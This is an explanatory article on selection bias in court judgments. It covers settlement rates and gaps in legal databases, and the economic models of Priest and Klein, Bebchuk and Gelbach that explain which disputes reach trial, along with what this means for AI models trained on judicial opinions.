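# Selection bias in decided cases: which disputes reach judgment and what AI models learn from them

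## How disputes end and which ones leave a record

Selection bias in decided cases is the error that comes from treating court judgments as typical of legal disputes. Most disputes never produce a judgment. People decide not to complain, lawyers turn cases down, insurers pay, and plaintiffs run out of money or patience. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that the disputes courts try are therefore an unrepresentative sample. Klerman and Lee report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025) that later research has largely supported this claim.

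The problem now affects AI models too. Developers train some models on past cases to predict who will win a lawsuit, and they train general-purpose language models on huge collections of text that include judicial opinions. In both, the cases come from disputes that left a written record.

A *dispute* is any disagreement that someone could take to court, even if no one does. A *decided case* is a dispute that ended with a court ruling on who wins, either at trial or on a motion (a request for a ruling, which can end a case early). A *selection effect* is a systematic difference between decided cases and all disputes, caused by how people sue, settle or give up.

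### One injury claim and its exits

Suppose a delivery van hits a car and the car's driver breaks her wrist. She thinks the van's driver was careless, but the company that owns the van denies it.

She may do nothing, as many people do, and then her problem leaves no legal text. Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* collects the American survey evidence. A 1994 study by the American Bar Association found that half of low- and moderate-income households had recently faced a civil legal problem, and that only a quarter to a third turned to the justice system. A 2017 study by the country's largest funder of civil legal aid found that low-income households received inadequate or no legal help for 86% of their civil legal problems. Those surveys cover evictions, debts and benefit disputes, where there is little money to pay a lawyer, and a claim for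 a broken wrist against an insured company is a better prospect for one.

If she does look for a lawyer, the lawyer has to agree to take the case. American injury lawyers usually work for a contingent fee, a share of whatever the client recovers and nothing if she loses, so they have good reason to decline weak or small claims. This screening can distort a model's forecasts. Alexander points out that when a forecasting tool uses the lawyer's name as an input and the name predicts victory, the tool may be picking up the lawyer's skill at choosing cases. A new client with a bad case would then get an overly optimistic forecast just by hiring that lawyer.

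She may drop the claim, or the company's insurer may offer money before anyone sues. If she accepts, she signs a release and the paperwork stays in private files. New York City is a partial exception, because lawyers there file a closing statement when a contingent-fee claim ends, giving the amount of any settlement or judgment, the lawyer's fee and the expenses. Klerman (2017), in *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*, used the statements for 2004 to 2013 and found that 84% of the claims settled and that judges resolved very few by motion. The statements are confidential, so only a handful of researchers can use them and AI models are unlikely to be trained on them.

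If the offer is too low, she files a lawsuit, and the public record begins. Her complaint sets out her version of events. The court opens a docket sheet, a running list of what happens in the case, and every later exit should leave at least a line on it. (A car accident would usually go to a state court. The federal courts appear so often in this research because they share one electronic records system, while states and counties each keep their own.)

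If the company never answers the complaint, the judge can enter a default judgment, and the plaintiff wins without any contest over the facts. An insured van company will rarely let this happen, but debtors often do. *Speedy Adjudication in Hard Cases and Low Settlement Rates in Easy Cases* (Chang and Hubbard, 2019) compares Taiwanese courts with US federal courts and finds that simple debt-collection suits, which are numerous in both, frequently end in default. A default mostly shows that the defendant did not respond, even though it appears in a table of outcomes as a clear win for the plaintiff.

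More likely, the company responds by asking the judge to dismiss the suit. In federal court, it could argue under Rule 12(b), for example, that the court lacks jurisdiction or that the complaint describes nothing the law forbids. A judge who agrees can end the case before either side has produced evidence. A data set might record that as a win for the defendant, even if the judge ruled only that she had sued in the wrong court and did not consider how carefully anyone drove.

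The two sides may also settle after the lawsuit has begun, perhaps once the company's lawyers have seen the X-rays. The docket then shows an entry such as a joint motion to dismiss, with no winner and normally no sum. If they don't settle, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on the ground that the important facts are not in real dispute. Judges often explain these rulings at length, so they produce a lot of text. A trial may produce less, because a jury can return a verdict without reasons, though a judge sitting alone writes findings. When there is an opinion, its account of the accident is written by a judge or a judge's clerk, who usually already knows the result.

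Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker (2024) counted these endings in *Settlement as Construct*, using machine-learning models to label about 12 million docket entries from 346,916 federal civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. They left out categories such as bankruptcy and Social Security appeals, where settlement has a different meaning or none. They identified exactly one ending in 292,911 cases. The table below gives their share for each ending, and its last column describes what that ending typically gives an AI model to learn from.

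| Ending | Share of single-ending cases | What is left to train on |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, with some sign of mutual agreement | 29.5% | Docket entry with no winner |
| Voluntary dismissal only | 25.9% | Docket entry; the plaintiff may have been paid or may have given up |
| Other dismissal | 22.7% | Docket entry; the type of dismissal is unclear |
| Transfer or remand to another court | 8.5% | The ending, if any, sits in another court's records |
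| Rule 12(b) dismissal | 5.8% | Order, sometimes an opinion; the defendant wins, at least for now |
| Summary judgment | 4.1% | Order, often an opinion, with a clear winner |
| Default judgment | 2.6% | Short order; the plaintiff wins unopposed |
| Administrative closing | 0.5% | Docket entry with no outcome |
| Trial | 0.4% | Verdict or findings, with a clear winner |

Rule 12(b) dismissals, summary judgments and trials together make up about 10% of these cases. That is a reasonable first estimate of the share of federal lawsuits that become decided cases, but it leaves out disputes that ended before anyone filed a lawsuit.

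About 12% of the full set had more than one ending, and in 84% of those the parties had settled or dropped at least part of the case. The models classified 1,095 cases as ending only in a trial and another 1,000 as ending in both a trial and a settlement or voluntary dismissal. So selection also happens within lawsuits. In our driver's case, the verdict might cover the van company but not the van's manufacturer, which paid her two years earlier, and someone who read only the verdict could easily miss that payment.

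An opinion can also come from a case that later settled. Alexander and colleagues cite a 2009 study by the Institute for the Advancement of the American Legal System, which found that many cases settle shortly after a judge refuses to dismiss them or to grant summary judgment. The judge may explain the refusal in a thirty-page opinion, which can end up in a language model's training text even though nobody ever ruled on who should win.

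### Why the settlement rate is not one minus the trial rate

Settlements and voluntary dismissals together made up 55% of the single-ending cases that Alexander and colleagues counted, far below the often-repeated figure that 95% of civil cases settle. They trace the 95% figure to studies that subtracted the number of trials from the number of filings and counted the rest as settlements. Trials were 0.4% of the single-ending cases, so the same subtraction would give a settlement rate of 99.6%. It would count as settlements the 44% of cases that ended in other ways, including rulings on motions, defaults and transfers. Klerman and Lee note that Priest and Klein also used this subtraction, inferring a 99% settlement rate from a 1% trial rate.

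Klerman and Lee conclude that a better estimate of the US settlement rate is about two-thirds. In *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?* (2009), Eisenberg and Lanvers found a similar combined rate, 66.9%, in about 3,300 cases from two federal districts, one in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia. Outside the United States the rate is often 20% or lower, according to a 2022 study of the largest economies by Yun-chien Chang and Daniel Klerman, which Klerman and Lee cite.

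Eisenberg and Lanvers thought the search for one true settlement rate "futile", because the right count depends on the question. A count of how often plaintiffs get something should exclude those who gave up and withdrew, but a count of lawsuits that end without a final ruling should include them. The docket often doesn't show whether a plaintiff settled or gave up, and the choice of what to count changes the rate a lot. Alexander and colleagues found a settlement or voluntary dismissal, of all or part of the case, in 57% of their lawsuits. The figure fell to 30% when they counted only entries with some sign of mutual agreement, and rose to 63% when they added endings that the official court statistics had recorded but their models had missed.

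The rate also varies widely around the average, by type of suit and by district. In suits over unpaid wages, disability access, copyright and consumer credit, between 75% and 80% of single-ending cases closed by settlement or voluntary dismissal. In suits over prison conditions, the share was around 15% or less. One federal district in West Virginia resolved about 77% of its cases that way, while one in Tennessee resolved 27%. If opinions come mostly from cases that end in other ways, a collection of federal opinions will over-represent prisoners and under-represent unpaid workers, relative to the lawsuits each group files.

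Chang and Hubbard put the settlement rate below 25% in Taiwan in 2010–2015, even on a broad definition of settlement, and above 70% in US federal courts in 2010–2013. Summary judgment barely existed in Taiwan but made up nearly a third of judgments on the merits in the federal courts. Taiwanese judgments therefore cover a much larger share of the disputes that reached court, although many of them will be default judgments. Neither country's judgments cover disputes that never reached court.

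### Gaps in the databases

A dispute can reach a written opinion and still be missing from the data. Alexander's chapter gives an example from a 2020 *ABA Journal* article. Counts of the opinions on motions for summary judgment that Judge Barbara Lynn, of the federal court in northern Texas, had issued in patent cases ranged from nine to thirty-two, depending on the commercial research product.

The product with nine opinions lacked at least 23, assuming the highest count was right. Random gaps would make an estimate of the judge's habits noisier but not biased, whereas leaving out the short denials, for example, would bias it. Outsiders have trouble finding out which happened because the large legal research companies protect their collections with high fees, restrictive terms and sometimes lawsuits.

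Missing opinions are probably a smaller problem than the many rulings issued without one. In *Understanding Litigation Risk*, Lahav calls the data behind commercial analytics "just the tip of the iceberg" and describes a hypothetical judge who grants summary judgment in 60% of published opinions in employment discrimination cases. If those opinions cover only 10% of such cases before that judge, and the outcomes of the other 90% are unknown, the judge's true rate could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. Lahav adds that cases with published opinions are probably special in some way. American courts call opinions "unpublished" when they release them without making them binding precedent, and the analytics services may well include those. The data entirely omit cases that ended in a bare order or a settlement.

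Court records would fill some of the gaps if they were cheap. PACER, the federal courts' online records system, charges ten cents a page, up to three dollars a document. The team behind SCALES, an open-data project that supplied the dockets for Alexander and colleagues, estimated that buying every public docket sheet and document from 2016 alone would cost more than $5.5 million. SCALES therefore holds mostly docket sheets, including those of every federal case filed in 2016 and 2017. Unlike a collection of opinions, it covers settled lawsuits as well as decided ones, but a docket line records that someone filed a motion and gives little idea of what happened on the way to the outcome.

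The outcome labels also have gaps. The standard source for federal case outcomes, the Integrated Database of the Federal Judicial Center (the courts' research agency), generally allows one code per case. Alexander and colleagues found 37,915 cases whose dockets showed a settlement or voluntary dismissal that the official code did not, over half of them coded as "other dismissal". A model trained on those codes is trained on these errors too.

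### Two kinds of model

An *outcome predictor* is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates how a case will end. Its training data is in effect a table with one row per case, with columns for features such as the type of claim, the court, the judge and the facts, and a final column for the outcome. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when two researchers used a method called k-nearest neighbours to forecast the outcomes of Canadian property tax disputes. It finds the past cases most similar to the new one and predicts their most common result.

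Suppose the ten accidents most like our driver's all settled. None of them has a winner, so none is in the table, and this method uses the closest accidents that a court did decide. Those may differ from hers in exactly the ways that led the parties to keep litigating instead of settling. Machine learning researchers use the term *selective labels* for data like this, where people's earlier choices determine which cases have a known outcome.

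A general language model, the kind behind a chatbot, can be trained without labeled case outcomes. Developers train it to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text. The model that Alexander and colleagues used is a small example. Its makers first trained it on general text, including thousands of books and all of English Wikipedia. The SCALES team then hid about 15% of the words and numbers in 11 million docket entries and trained it to fill them in. The model got labels only after that, in the form of a few thousand hand-marked entries for each type of event. The big commercial models are trained on court opinions alongside statutes, textbooks, news reports and lawyers' blog posts, and some of that other text discusses settled disputes.

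When a dispute settles, an outcome predictor is missing a row of data, and the likely result is a wrong probability. A language model is missing text, so it may learn a skewed picture of what disputes are like, or of what the law requires of van drivers, without producing any number that someone could check. The language model also trains on opinions from cases that never reached a final ruling, which a predictor of final outcomes would have to discard.

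The missing disputes raise two questions. How do they affect what a model learns about who wins and what the law requires? And does using the model change which disputes go missing? If our driver and the van company both consult a predictor that gives her a 70% chance of winning, they may settle, and her case will never enter the next version's training data. Lahav saw a similar problem even for a hypothetical researcher with every federal case on file, because once people know what has predicted past outcomes, they will behave differently, and the old pattern may stop holding.

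## Which disputes should reach judgment: the economic models

Whether the driver with the broken wrist ends up in a database of judgments depends largely on what she and the van company each expect from a trial. Trials cost both sides money, so if both expected the same verdict, they could both do better by settling for roughly that amount. Economists have two main explanations for why some disputes still go to trial. Under *divergent expectations*, the two sides estimate the outcome differently, and the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no sum satisfies both. Under *asymmetric information*, one side knows more about the case, and the other has to bargain without that knowledge. The two explanations predict that different disputes go to trial, so they also differ on which disputes appear in the training data of an AI model trained on judgments.

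### Disputes as points on a line

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, built the best-known model of divergent expectations. They reduce each dispute to a single number, y, which measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short of what the law requires. The plaintiff wins at trial if y is at or above the *decision standard*, y∗, and otherwise the defendant wins. Trial outcomes in this model involve no randomness, and the only uncertainty is in the parties' predictions.

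*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) uses a driver's speed as an example, which fits the van well. Suppose the only open question is whether the van was exceeding a 30 mph limit. Then y is the van's true speed and y∗ is 30. Neither side knows the true speed, but the van's driver remembers a glance at the speedometer, the injured driver has an impression of how fast the van approached, and both sides have the skid marks and the witnesses.

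The plaintiff's estimate is yp = y + εp and the defendant's is yd = y + εd. The errors εp and εd are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, with a standard deviation of σ. If σ is 5 mph, about two thirds of estimates fall within 5 mph of the truth. Each side knows the standard and how large its own errors tend to be, so it can turn its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff wins. The plaintiff's estimate of this probability is Pp and the defendant's is Pd. If our driver puts the van at 35 mph, one standard deviation over the limit, she gives herself an 84% chance. If the company puts it at 25 mph, it gives her 16%.

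The remaining symbols are sums of money. J is the award if the plaintiff wins. Cp and Cd are what a trial would cost the plaintiff and the defendant, and Sp and Sd are what it would cost each of them to settle. The plaintiff expects Pp × J − Cp from a trial, so the smallest settlement she will accept is that amount plus Sp. The most the defendant will pay is Pd × J + Cd − Sd. They go to trial if her minimum is above its maximum:

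Pp × J − Cp + Sp > Pd × J + Cd − Sd

Writing C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs together, this becomes

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

The right-hand side, often called K, is what the parties would jointly save by settling, as a share of the award. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chances exceeds the defendant's by more than K. Suppose the award would be $90,000, a trial would cost each side $20,000 and settling would cost each side $5,000. K is then 30,000/90,000, or one third. If the plaintiff puts her chances at 84% and the defendant puts them at 16%, she will accept no less than $60,600 and the defendant will pay no more than $29,400, so they go to trial. If they put her chances at 60% and 40%, she would accept $39,000 and the defendant would pay up to $51,000, so they settle.

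The model assumes that the parties always settle when some sum would suit both. Klerman and Lee point out that this is much less obvious than the converse, that a trial is certain when no sum would suit both. Parties who could agree on a sum may still fail to settle because each is holding out for a better one.

### Why tried cases cluster near the standard

The same disagreement about the facts can produce a large or a tiny disagreement about the plaintiff's chances. Klerman and Lee give an example, restated here in van speeds with σ at 5 mph. A plaintiff who estimates exactly 30 mph puts her chances at 50%. A company whose estimate is one standard deviation lower, at 25 mph, puts them at 16%. The gap is 34 percentage points, just enough for a trial when K is one third.

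If both estimates are 10 mph lower, the plaintiff thinks the van was doing 20 and the company thinks 15. They still disagree by 5 mph, but she puts her chances at 2.2% and the company puts them at 0.1%. The gap is only about 2 points, so they settle for a small sum unless settling would save them almost nothing. The gap is small because most of the area under a bell curve lies around the middle. Sliding the curve by 5 mph moves a lot of area across the standard when the middle of the curve is near it, but very little when only the tail reaches that far. The same is true above the limit, where estimates of 45 and 40 both mean that the plaintiff will almost certainly win.

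In this model, a dispute's probability of going to trial depends on its distance from the standard. With K at one third, a dispute exactly at the standard goes to trial about 22% of the time. At that point each side's estimate of the odds is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the plaintiff's exceeds the company's by more than a third in two cases out of nine. The probability of trial falls to about 4% two standard deviations away, at 20 or 40 mph, and to below 1% at three. Even the closest disputes therefore mostly settle, but those that go to trial come mainly from near the standard.

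How this distorts the win rate depends on how accurate the parties' estimates are. Suppose the speeds in all disputes of this kind follow a bell curve centred on 25 mph with a standard deviation of 5 mph. Plaintiffs would then win 16% of cases if every dispute went to trial. The table gives the model's approximate results when K is one third and each side judges its odds from its own estimate alone, as Priest and Klein assumed.

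| Standard deviation of each side's error | Share of disputes that go to trial | Plaintiff win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 13% | 23% |
| 2.5 mph | 7% | 31% |
| 1 mph | 3% | 41% |

As the parties get better at estimating, they settle more disputes, and the few that remain lie closer to 30 mph. About half of those are just above 30 mph and half just below, even though most of the original disputes were well below it.

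### Five hypotheses and their proofs

Priest and Klein supported their conclusions with simulations and graphs but did not prove them. Formal proofs came more than thirty years later, in Lee and Klerman's *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* (2016). Part of the difficulty was that readers had treated several claims as a single "50 percent" result, and some of those claims hold up much better than others.

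The *trial selection hypothesis* is that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. Lee and Klerman proved it for any distribution of disputes that is bounded, strictly positive and continuous. The distribution can be lopsided or have several peaks, as long as it has no gaps, sudden jumps or infinitely tall spikes. They add that gaps and jumps matter only at the standard itself.

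The *fifty-percent limit hypothesis* is that the plaintiff win rate at trial approaches 50% as the parties' estimates become more and more accurate. Lee and Klerman proved this too, under the same conditions, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. If a pair of errors would send a dispute some distance above the standard to trial, then swapping the errors between the parties and reversing their signs would send a dispute the same distance below the standard to trial, because the gap between Pp and Pd is the same. The two pairs of errors are equally likely, so disputes at equal distances above and below the standard are equally likely to reach trial. If disputes were spread evenly along the line, plaintiffs would therefore win exactly half the trials, however inaccurate the parties were. Real disputes are not spread evenly, but almost any smooth distribution is nearly flat over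 a short enough stretch, and accurate parties go to trial only over disputes in a very short stretch around the standard.

The result holds whether or not the parties know how disputes in general are spread along the line and adjust their odds to match. Its weakness is that it describes only what happens as the parties' errors approach zero. If errors vanished, each side would know who was going to win, and there would be no trials and no win rate. Priest and Klein thought American courts were close to this limit because they believed nearly all disputes settled, but the settlement rate of about two-thirds suggests that they were wrong. Klerman and Lee also criticise their figure for K. Priest and Klein took one third because lawyers' contingent fees were usually a third of the recovery. But a client on that arrangement pays a third whether she settles or wins at trial, so the fee does not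 measure any saving from settling, and it leaves out the defendant's costs.

The *fifty-percent bias hypothesis* is that, in courts some way from the limit, the win rate at trial will be closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. All three rows of the table above fit the hypothesis, but they rely on the bell curve. Lee and Klerman showed that, with equal stakes, it holds whenever the parties are accurate enough. When the parties are less accurate, it is sometimes false, but it still holds if the distribution of disputes is both symmetric and log-concave (roughly, it has a single peak and tails that thin out quickly). Neither property is enough alone. Nobody can inspect the distribution of real disputes for symmetry, so a researcher who sees a win rate of 35% in a set of judgments cannot safely conclude that the rate for all disputes was lower still.

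The *asymmetric stakes hypothesis* predicts that when a lawsuit matters more to one side, that side will win more than half the trials, because it tends to settle the disputes it might lose. A manufacturer sued over a defective product may fear for its reputation as well as the award. A patent owner has more to lose than the firm it sues, because a ruling that the patent is invalid would end its claims against everyone else. Lee and Klerman proved the hypothesis in the limit. In their model, the plaintiff gains αJ from a win and the defendant loses J, so a case goes to trial when αPp − Pd > K. If α is large enough, cases go to trial even when the parties agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning. Suppose K is one third, and a win that would cost the defendant $90,000 is worth $135,000 to the plaintiff. Even if both sides are certain she will win, she wants at least $120,000 and the defendant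 will pay no more than $105,000. Plaintiffs would then win every trial in the limit.

Finally, the *no inferences hypothesis* is that selection is so strong that the win rate at trial carries no information about the law or the judges. Under it, a law more generous to plaintiffs would change which disputes settle, but plaintiffs would still win the same share of trials. This hypothesis matters most to anyone who wants to learn about the law from judgments. Klerman and Lee have shown that it is generally false, though how much can be inferred from win rates remains in dispute.

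### When one side knows more

*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk 1984) presents a rival to the model Priest and Klein published the same year. In Bebchuk's model, the defendant knows how likely he is to lose at trial, while the plaintiff knows only how that likelihood is distributed across defendants. She demands a single sum to settle, and he either pays it or goes to trial. Economists call this a *screening* model because the plaintiff's demand sorts defendants by what they know about their chances of losing.

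Suppose that in half of the lawsuits against van companies, the driver was texting and the company would lose at trial with probability 80%. In the other half, the driver was paying attention and the company would lose with probability 20%. Each company knows which group it is in, but the plaintiff knows only that the odds are even. In thousands of dollars, the award is 100 and a trial costs each side 10. Settling costs nothing. A company in the 80% group expects a trial to cost it 80 + 10 = 90, so it will accept any demand up to 90. A company in the 20% group will accept any demand up to 30. The plaintiff can demand 90, demand 30, or go to trial without settling.

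| Plaintiff's demand | From the 80% group | From the 20% group | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Settlement of 30 | Settlement of 30 | 30 |
| 90 | Settlement of 90 | Trial, worth 20 − 10 = 10 | 50 |
| More than 90 | Trial, worth 80 − 10 = 70 | Trial, worth 10 | 40 |

The plaintiff does best by demanding 90. The texting companies pay and the others go to trial, where plaintiffs win 20% of the time. If every dispute had gone to trial, plaintiffs would have won 50%. An outcome predictor trained on these judgments would therefore underestimate the average new client's chances. Training it on more judgments would not fix this, because they would all come from the group in which plaintiffs win 20% of the time.

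Here, unlike in Priest and Klein's model, the disputes that reach trial are the ones that favour the better-informed side, however lopsided they are. In Bebchuk's full model, defendants' chances of losing vary over a range, and every defendant whose chance is below some cutoff refuses the settlement demand, including those who are nearly certain to win.

The outcome also depends on the mix of defendants. If more than three quarters of the companies were in the 20% group, the plaintiff would do better by demanding 30 from everyone, and no dispute would go to trial. The threat of trial must also be believable. When a company refuses to pay 90, the plaintiff can infer that it belongs to the 20% group, but she sues anyway because a trial is still worth 10 to her. If that group lost only 5% of the time, a trial would cost her more than she expected to win, and the company could refuse to pay,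 expecting her to drop the suit. In 1987, Barry Nalebuff studied plaintiffs who can drop a suit in this way and found that they bargain harder, as Daughety and Reinganum report in *Settlement and Trial* (2014).

Suppose instead that the plaintiffs know whether they have an 80% or a 20% chance of winning, and the company knows only that the two are equally common. The company makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer. Its cheapest choice is to offer 10, which a plaintiff with a 20% chance accepts because a trial is worth no more than that to her. Plaintiffs with an 80% chance refuse and win 80% of their trials. The win rate at trial has gone from 20% to 80%, although the disputes, the award and the law are the same as before.

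Shavell (1996), in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, generalized this observation. In a two-group model like the one above, one can choose the groups' chances so that plaintiffs win any given share of trials and would have won any other share of the settled disputes, had those gone to trial. Shavell concluded that 50% has no special status as a central tendency, in theory or in fact. This undercuts the fifty-percent bias but does not refute the fifty-percent limit, because the uninformed side in a screening model never becomes accurate.

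The informed side can also make the offer. Daughety and Reinganum describe the original version of this *signalling* model, by Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde, in which the plaintiff knows the true size of her losses and the defendant does not. Plaintiffs with larger losses demand more, and the defendant has to reject large demands more often, since otherwise every plaintiff would exaggerate. Every kind of plaintiff therefore sometimes goes to trial, and those with the largest claims do so most often. Klerman and Lee adapted the model so that disputes differ in the chance of winning instead of the size of the loss. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, gives the resulting rule for informed defendants. If a trial would cost the two sides a fifth of the award between them, a defendant certain to lose always settles. A defendant with an 80%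 chance of losing goes to trial 63% of the time, and one with a 20% chance does so 98% of the time. Selection again favours the informed side, but the probability of trial changes gradually, with no cutoff.

Keith Hylton had argued in 1993 that the better-informed party would generally win more often at trial. Hylton (2000), in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, extended the argument back to the accident itself. Potential injurers decide whether to take care, victims decide whether to sue, and defendants know whether they were careful. The court sometimes gets it wrong, and everyone knows how often. If all injurers were careful, or none were, no dispute would reach judgment, because a defendant's own conduct would no longer be a secret. When some are careful and some are not, careless defendants settle more often than careful ones, so the careful are over-represented at trial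 and plaintiffs generally win less than half the time. (Hylton's exception is a setting with small stakes where most injurers are careless.)

One of his results shows that win rates can be a misleading measure of how judges behave. If courts mistakenly hold careful defendants liable more often, the plaintiff win rate can fall rather than rise, because careless defendants may respond by settling more, which leaves a larger share of careful defendants at trial.

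### When both sides know something

In practice each side usually knows some of the facts better than the other. Klerman and colleagues give the example of an employee who sues for discrimination after losing her job. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer knows more about how her work compared with her colleagues'. Each also knows a good deal about both subjects, so their views of the case will tend to agree.

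Priest and Klein's model already has this structure, since both parties' estimates start from the same true y. Its critics object that the parties never talk to each other or bargain in any specified way. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who begin with the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions, cannot go on disagreeing. This might suggest that parties who talked would agree on the odds and always settle. Lee and Klerman answer that neither party has an obvious reason to be candid about its own weak points. They also offer a second reading of the model, in which the parties begin with different beliefs and Aumann's theorem does not apply. Two lawyers with the same file might, for example, have different views of what juries do.

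Klerman and colleagues then added explicit bargaining. In one version, one side makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Close disputes still go to trial and extreme ones mostly settle, as in Priest and Klein's result. But plaintiffs no longer win 50% of trials, because the side making the offer can use it to settle most of the disputes it would lose. If the plaintiff makes the offer, the disputes left for trial are mainly ones she is likely but not certain to win, so plaintiffs win more than half. They win less than half if the defendant makes the offer.

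In another version, the two sides submit sealed figures and settle at the midpoint if the defendant's offer is at least as high as the plaintiff's demand. (Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman had used the same procedure in a 2007 model in which each side's information is independent of the other's.) If the sides have equal costs and bargain equally hard, close disputes go to trial and the win rate can be 50%, but it can be far from 50% if one side bargains harder. Klerman and colleagues conclude that a lopsided win rate is weak evidence of lopsided cases, because most of the trials may have been close calls that leaned slightly towards the same side.

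### One framework for all the models

These models disagree about which disputes reach trial. Gelbach rewrote them in common terms and found that outcome data will rarely show which one describes real courts. He describes each model by three things, which together he calls its *reduced form*: how the two sides' beliefs about the plaintiff's chances are distributed across disputes, how often the plaintiff would win at trial in disputes with a given pair of beliefs, and a litigation rule, which gives the probability that a dispute with those beliefs goes to trial. The table describes four of the models in this way.

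| Model | Beliefs about the plaintiff's chances | Actual chances, given those beliefs | Litigation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priest and Klein | Both sides' beliefs vary from dispute to dispute | Depend on both beliefs | Trial if Pp − Pd exceeds K |
| Screening, informed defendant | The defendant's varies; the plaintiff always believes the average | Equal the defendant's belief | Trial if the defendant's belief is below a cutoff |
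| Signalling, informed defendant | As in screening, before any offer | Equal the defendant's belief | Trial more likely the lower the defendant's belief |
| Friedman and Wittman | Both vary, independently | Midpoint of the two beliefs | Trial if Pp − Pd exceeds a figure set by trial costs |

Gelbach proved that a generalised Priest-Klein model, in which costs and stakes may vary from dispute to dispute, can reproduce the reduced form of any of the others. The 80% and 20% companies illustrate this. The plaintiff knows only the average, so Pp is always 50%. Trial costs are 20 out of an award of 100, so K is 20%. When the company knows she has a 20% chance of winning, the gap is 30 points and Priest and Klein's condition sends the dispute to trial. When it knows she has an 80% chance, she is the more pessimistic side, and they settle. The same disputes go to trial as under Bebchuk's reasoning,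 with the same results. The settlement amounts could differ, but a set of judgments does not include them.

He also showed that accurate prediction by the parties does not guarantee a 50% win rate. In a rounded version of his example, both sides are sure the plaintiff will win in 60% of disputes and sure she will lose in 38%, and they are right each time. In another 1%, each side is sure it will lose, so they settle easily. In the last 1%, each side is sure it will win, and only these disputes go to trial. Suppose the plaintiff is right in 80% of the disputes where the parties disagree. Then plaintiffs win 80% of trials, but they would win 61% if every dispute were tried, so selection has moved the rate away from 50%. If each of the two groups in which the parties disagree shrinks from 1% to 0.01% of disputes, both parties are almost always right, but plaintiffs still win 80% of trials.

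This is consistent with Lee and Klerman's proof, which assumes that both sides make the same kind of errors. That assumption matters because if one side's lawyers are systematically better at judging cases, the win rate at trial can take any value, however good the lawyers are on average.

Gelbach considered whether a researcher could reject Priest and Klein's trial condition if they knew the stakes, the costs, the share of disputes that reach trial and the win rate, and assumed that parties' beliefs are right on average. If 10% of disputes went to trial, the researcher could reject the condition because of a low win rate only if the net cost of a trial exceeded 90% of what the plaintiff stood to gain, which is true of few lawsuits. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) points out that real researchers have had less information, since they have had to infer the parties' odds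 from trial rates and win rates.

### Inferring the law from win rates

A lawyer or an AI developer may not care which model is right, as long as judgments reveal something about the law. In the earlier example, the companies had either an 80% or a 20% chance of losing. If the legislature makes carelessness easier to prove, so that those chances rise to 90% and 30%, the plaintiff now demands 100, the 90% group pays and the 30% group goes to trial. The plaintiffs' win rate at trial rises from 20% to 30%, while the rate if every dispute were tried would have risen from 50% to 60%. In this example, the judgments alone would show the correct direction and size of the change, but in both years they would understate the rate for all disputes by 30 percentage points.

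Klerman and Lee (2014), in *Inferences from Litigated Cases*, argued that a large enough shift in the law toward plaintiffs raises their win rate at trial in the standard screening and signalling models, under a wide range of assumptions. The same is true of Priest and Klein's model, where the win rate is unresponsive to the law only in the limit where no disputes go to trial. In the speeding example, suppose the speed limit drops from 30 to 25 mph and people go on driving as before. Plaintiffs would now win 50% of all disputes instead of 16%. If the parties' errors have a standard deviation of 5 mph, the win rate at trial rises from 23% to 50%. If it is 1 mph, the rate rises from about 41% to 50%. Selection shrinks the change, but Klerman and Lee calculated that such changes should still be detectable in samples of reasonable size. Changes in damages are harder to infer from the win rate,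 because they can move it either way.

Gelbach thinks this is too optimistic. A new law changes both the odds in each dispute and which disputes settle, and the second effect can outweigh the first. Adding a third group of companies illustrates his counterexample. Suppose equal numbers of companies would lose with probability 20%, 50% and 80%, with the same award and costs as before. The plaintiff does best by demanding 90, which only the 80% group pays. The other two groups go to trial, where plaintiffs win 35% of cases. Then the law changes in plaintiffs' favour, and three quarters of the 20% group move up to 50%. The 50% group is now so large that the plaintiff does better by cutting her demand to 60, which both the 50% and the 80% groups will pay. Only the companies still in the 20% group go to trial, so the win rate at trial drops from 35% to 20%, although plaintiffs would now win 57.5%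 of disputes instead of 50% if every dispute were tried. A researcher who saw only the judgments would conclude that the law had turned against plaintiffs.

If the same companies had moved up to 80% instead of 50%, the plaintiff would have kept her demand at 90, and the win rate at trial would have risen from 35% to 44%. Klerman and Lee's proof applies to this second change but not to the first. It assumes that the weaker the defendants' position at a given level, the larger the proportion by which the new law increases their number. This condition is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. Gelbach objects that one can fairly expect only that a pro-plaintiff law will move defendants towards losing, not that it will move any particular defendants furthest. He thinks assuming their condition is hardly different from assuming that selection effects are too small to matter.

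He makes a similar complaint about their treatment of Priest and Klein's model, which assumes that the distribution of disputes is log-concave. A normal distribution is log-concave, but a Student's t distribution with 50 degrees of freedom is not, even though their graphs are almost indistinguishable. This objection is weaker than the counterexample. Log-concavity guarantees the result, but the result may well hold without it, and two nearly identical distributions should produce nearly identical win rates for most changes in the law.

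Still, Lee and Klerman themselves report another exception. If the parties know how disputes are distributed, use that knowledge to estimate their odds, and make small enough errors, a shift in the law towards plaintiffs may lower the plaintiff win rate at trial. The no inferences hypothesis is therefore false as a general claim, but it is also false that win rates always support inferences about the law. A change in the win rate is some evidence of a change in the law, and the evidence is better when there is independent reason to think that settlement demands have stayed about the same. Settlement demands are missing from a file of judgments and from the training data of a model built from it.

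## Plaintiff win rates in court statistics

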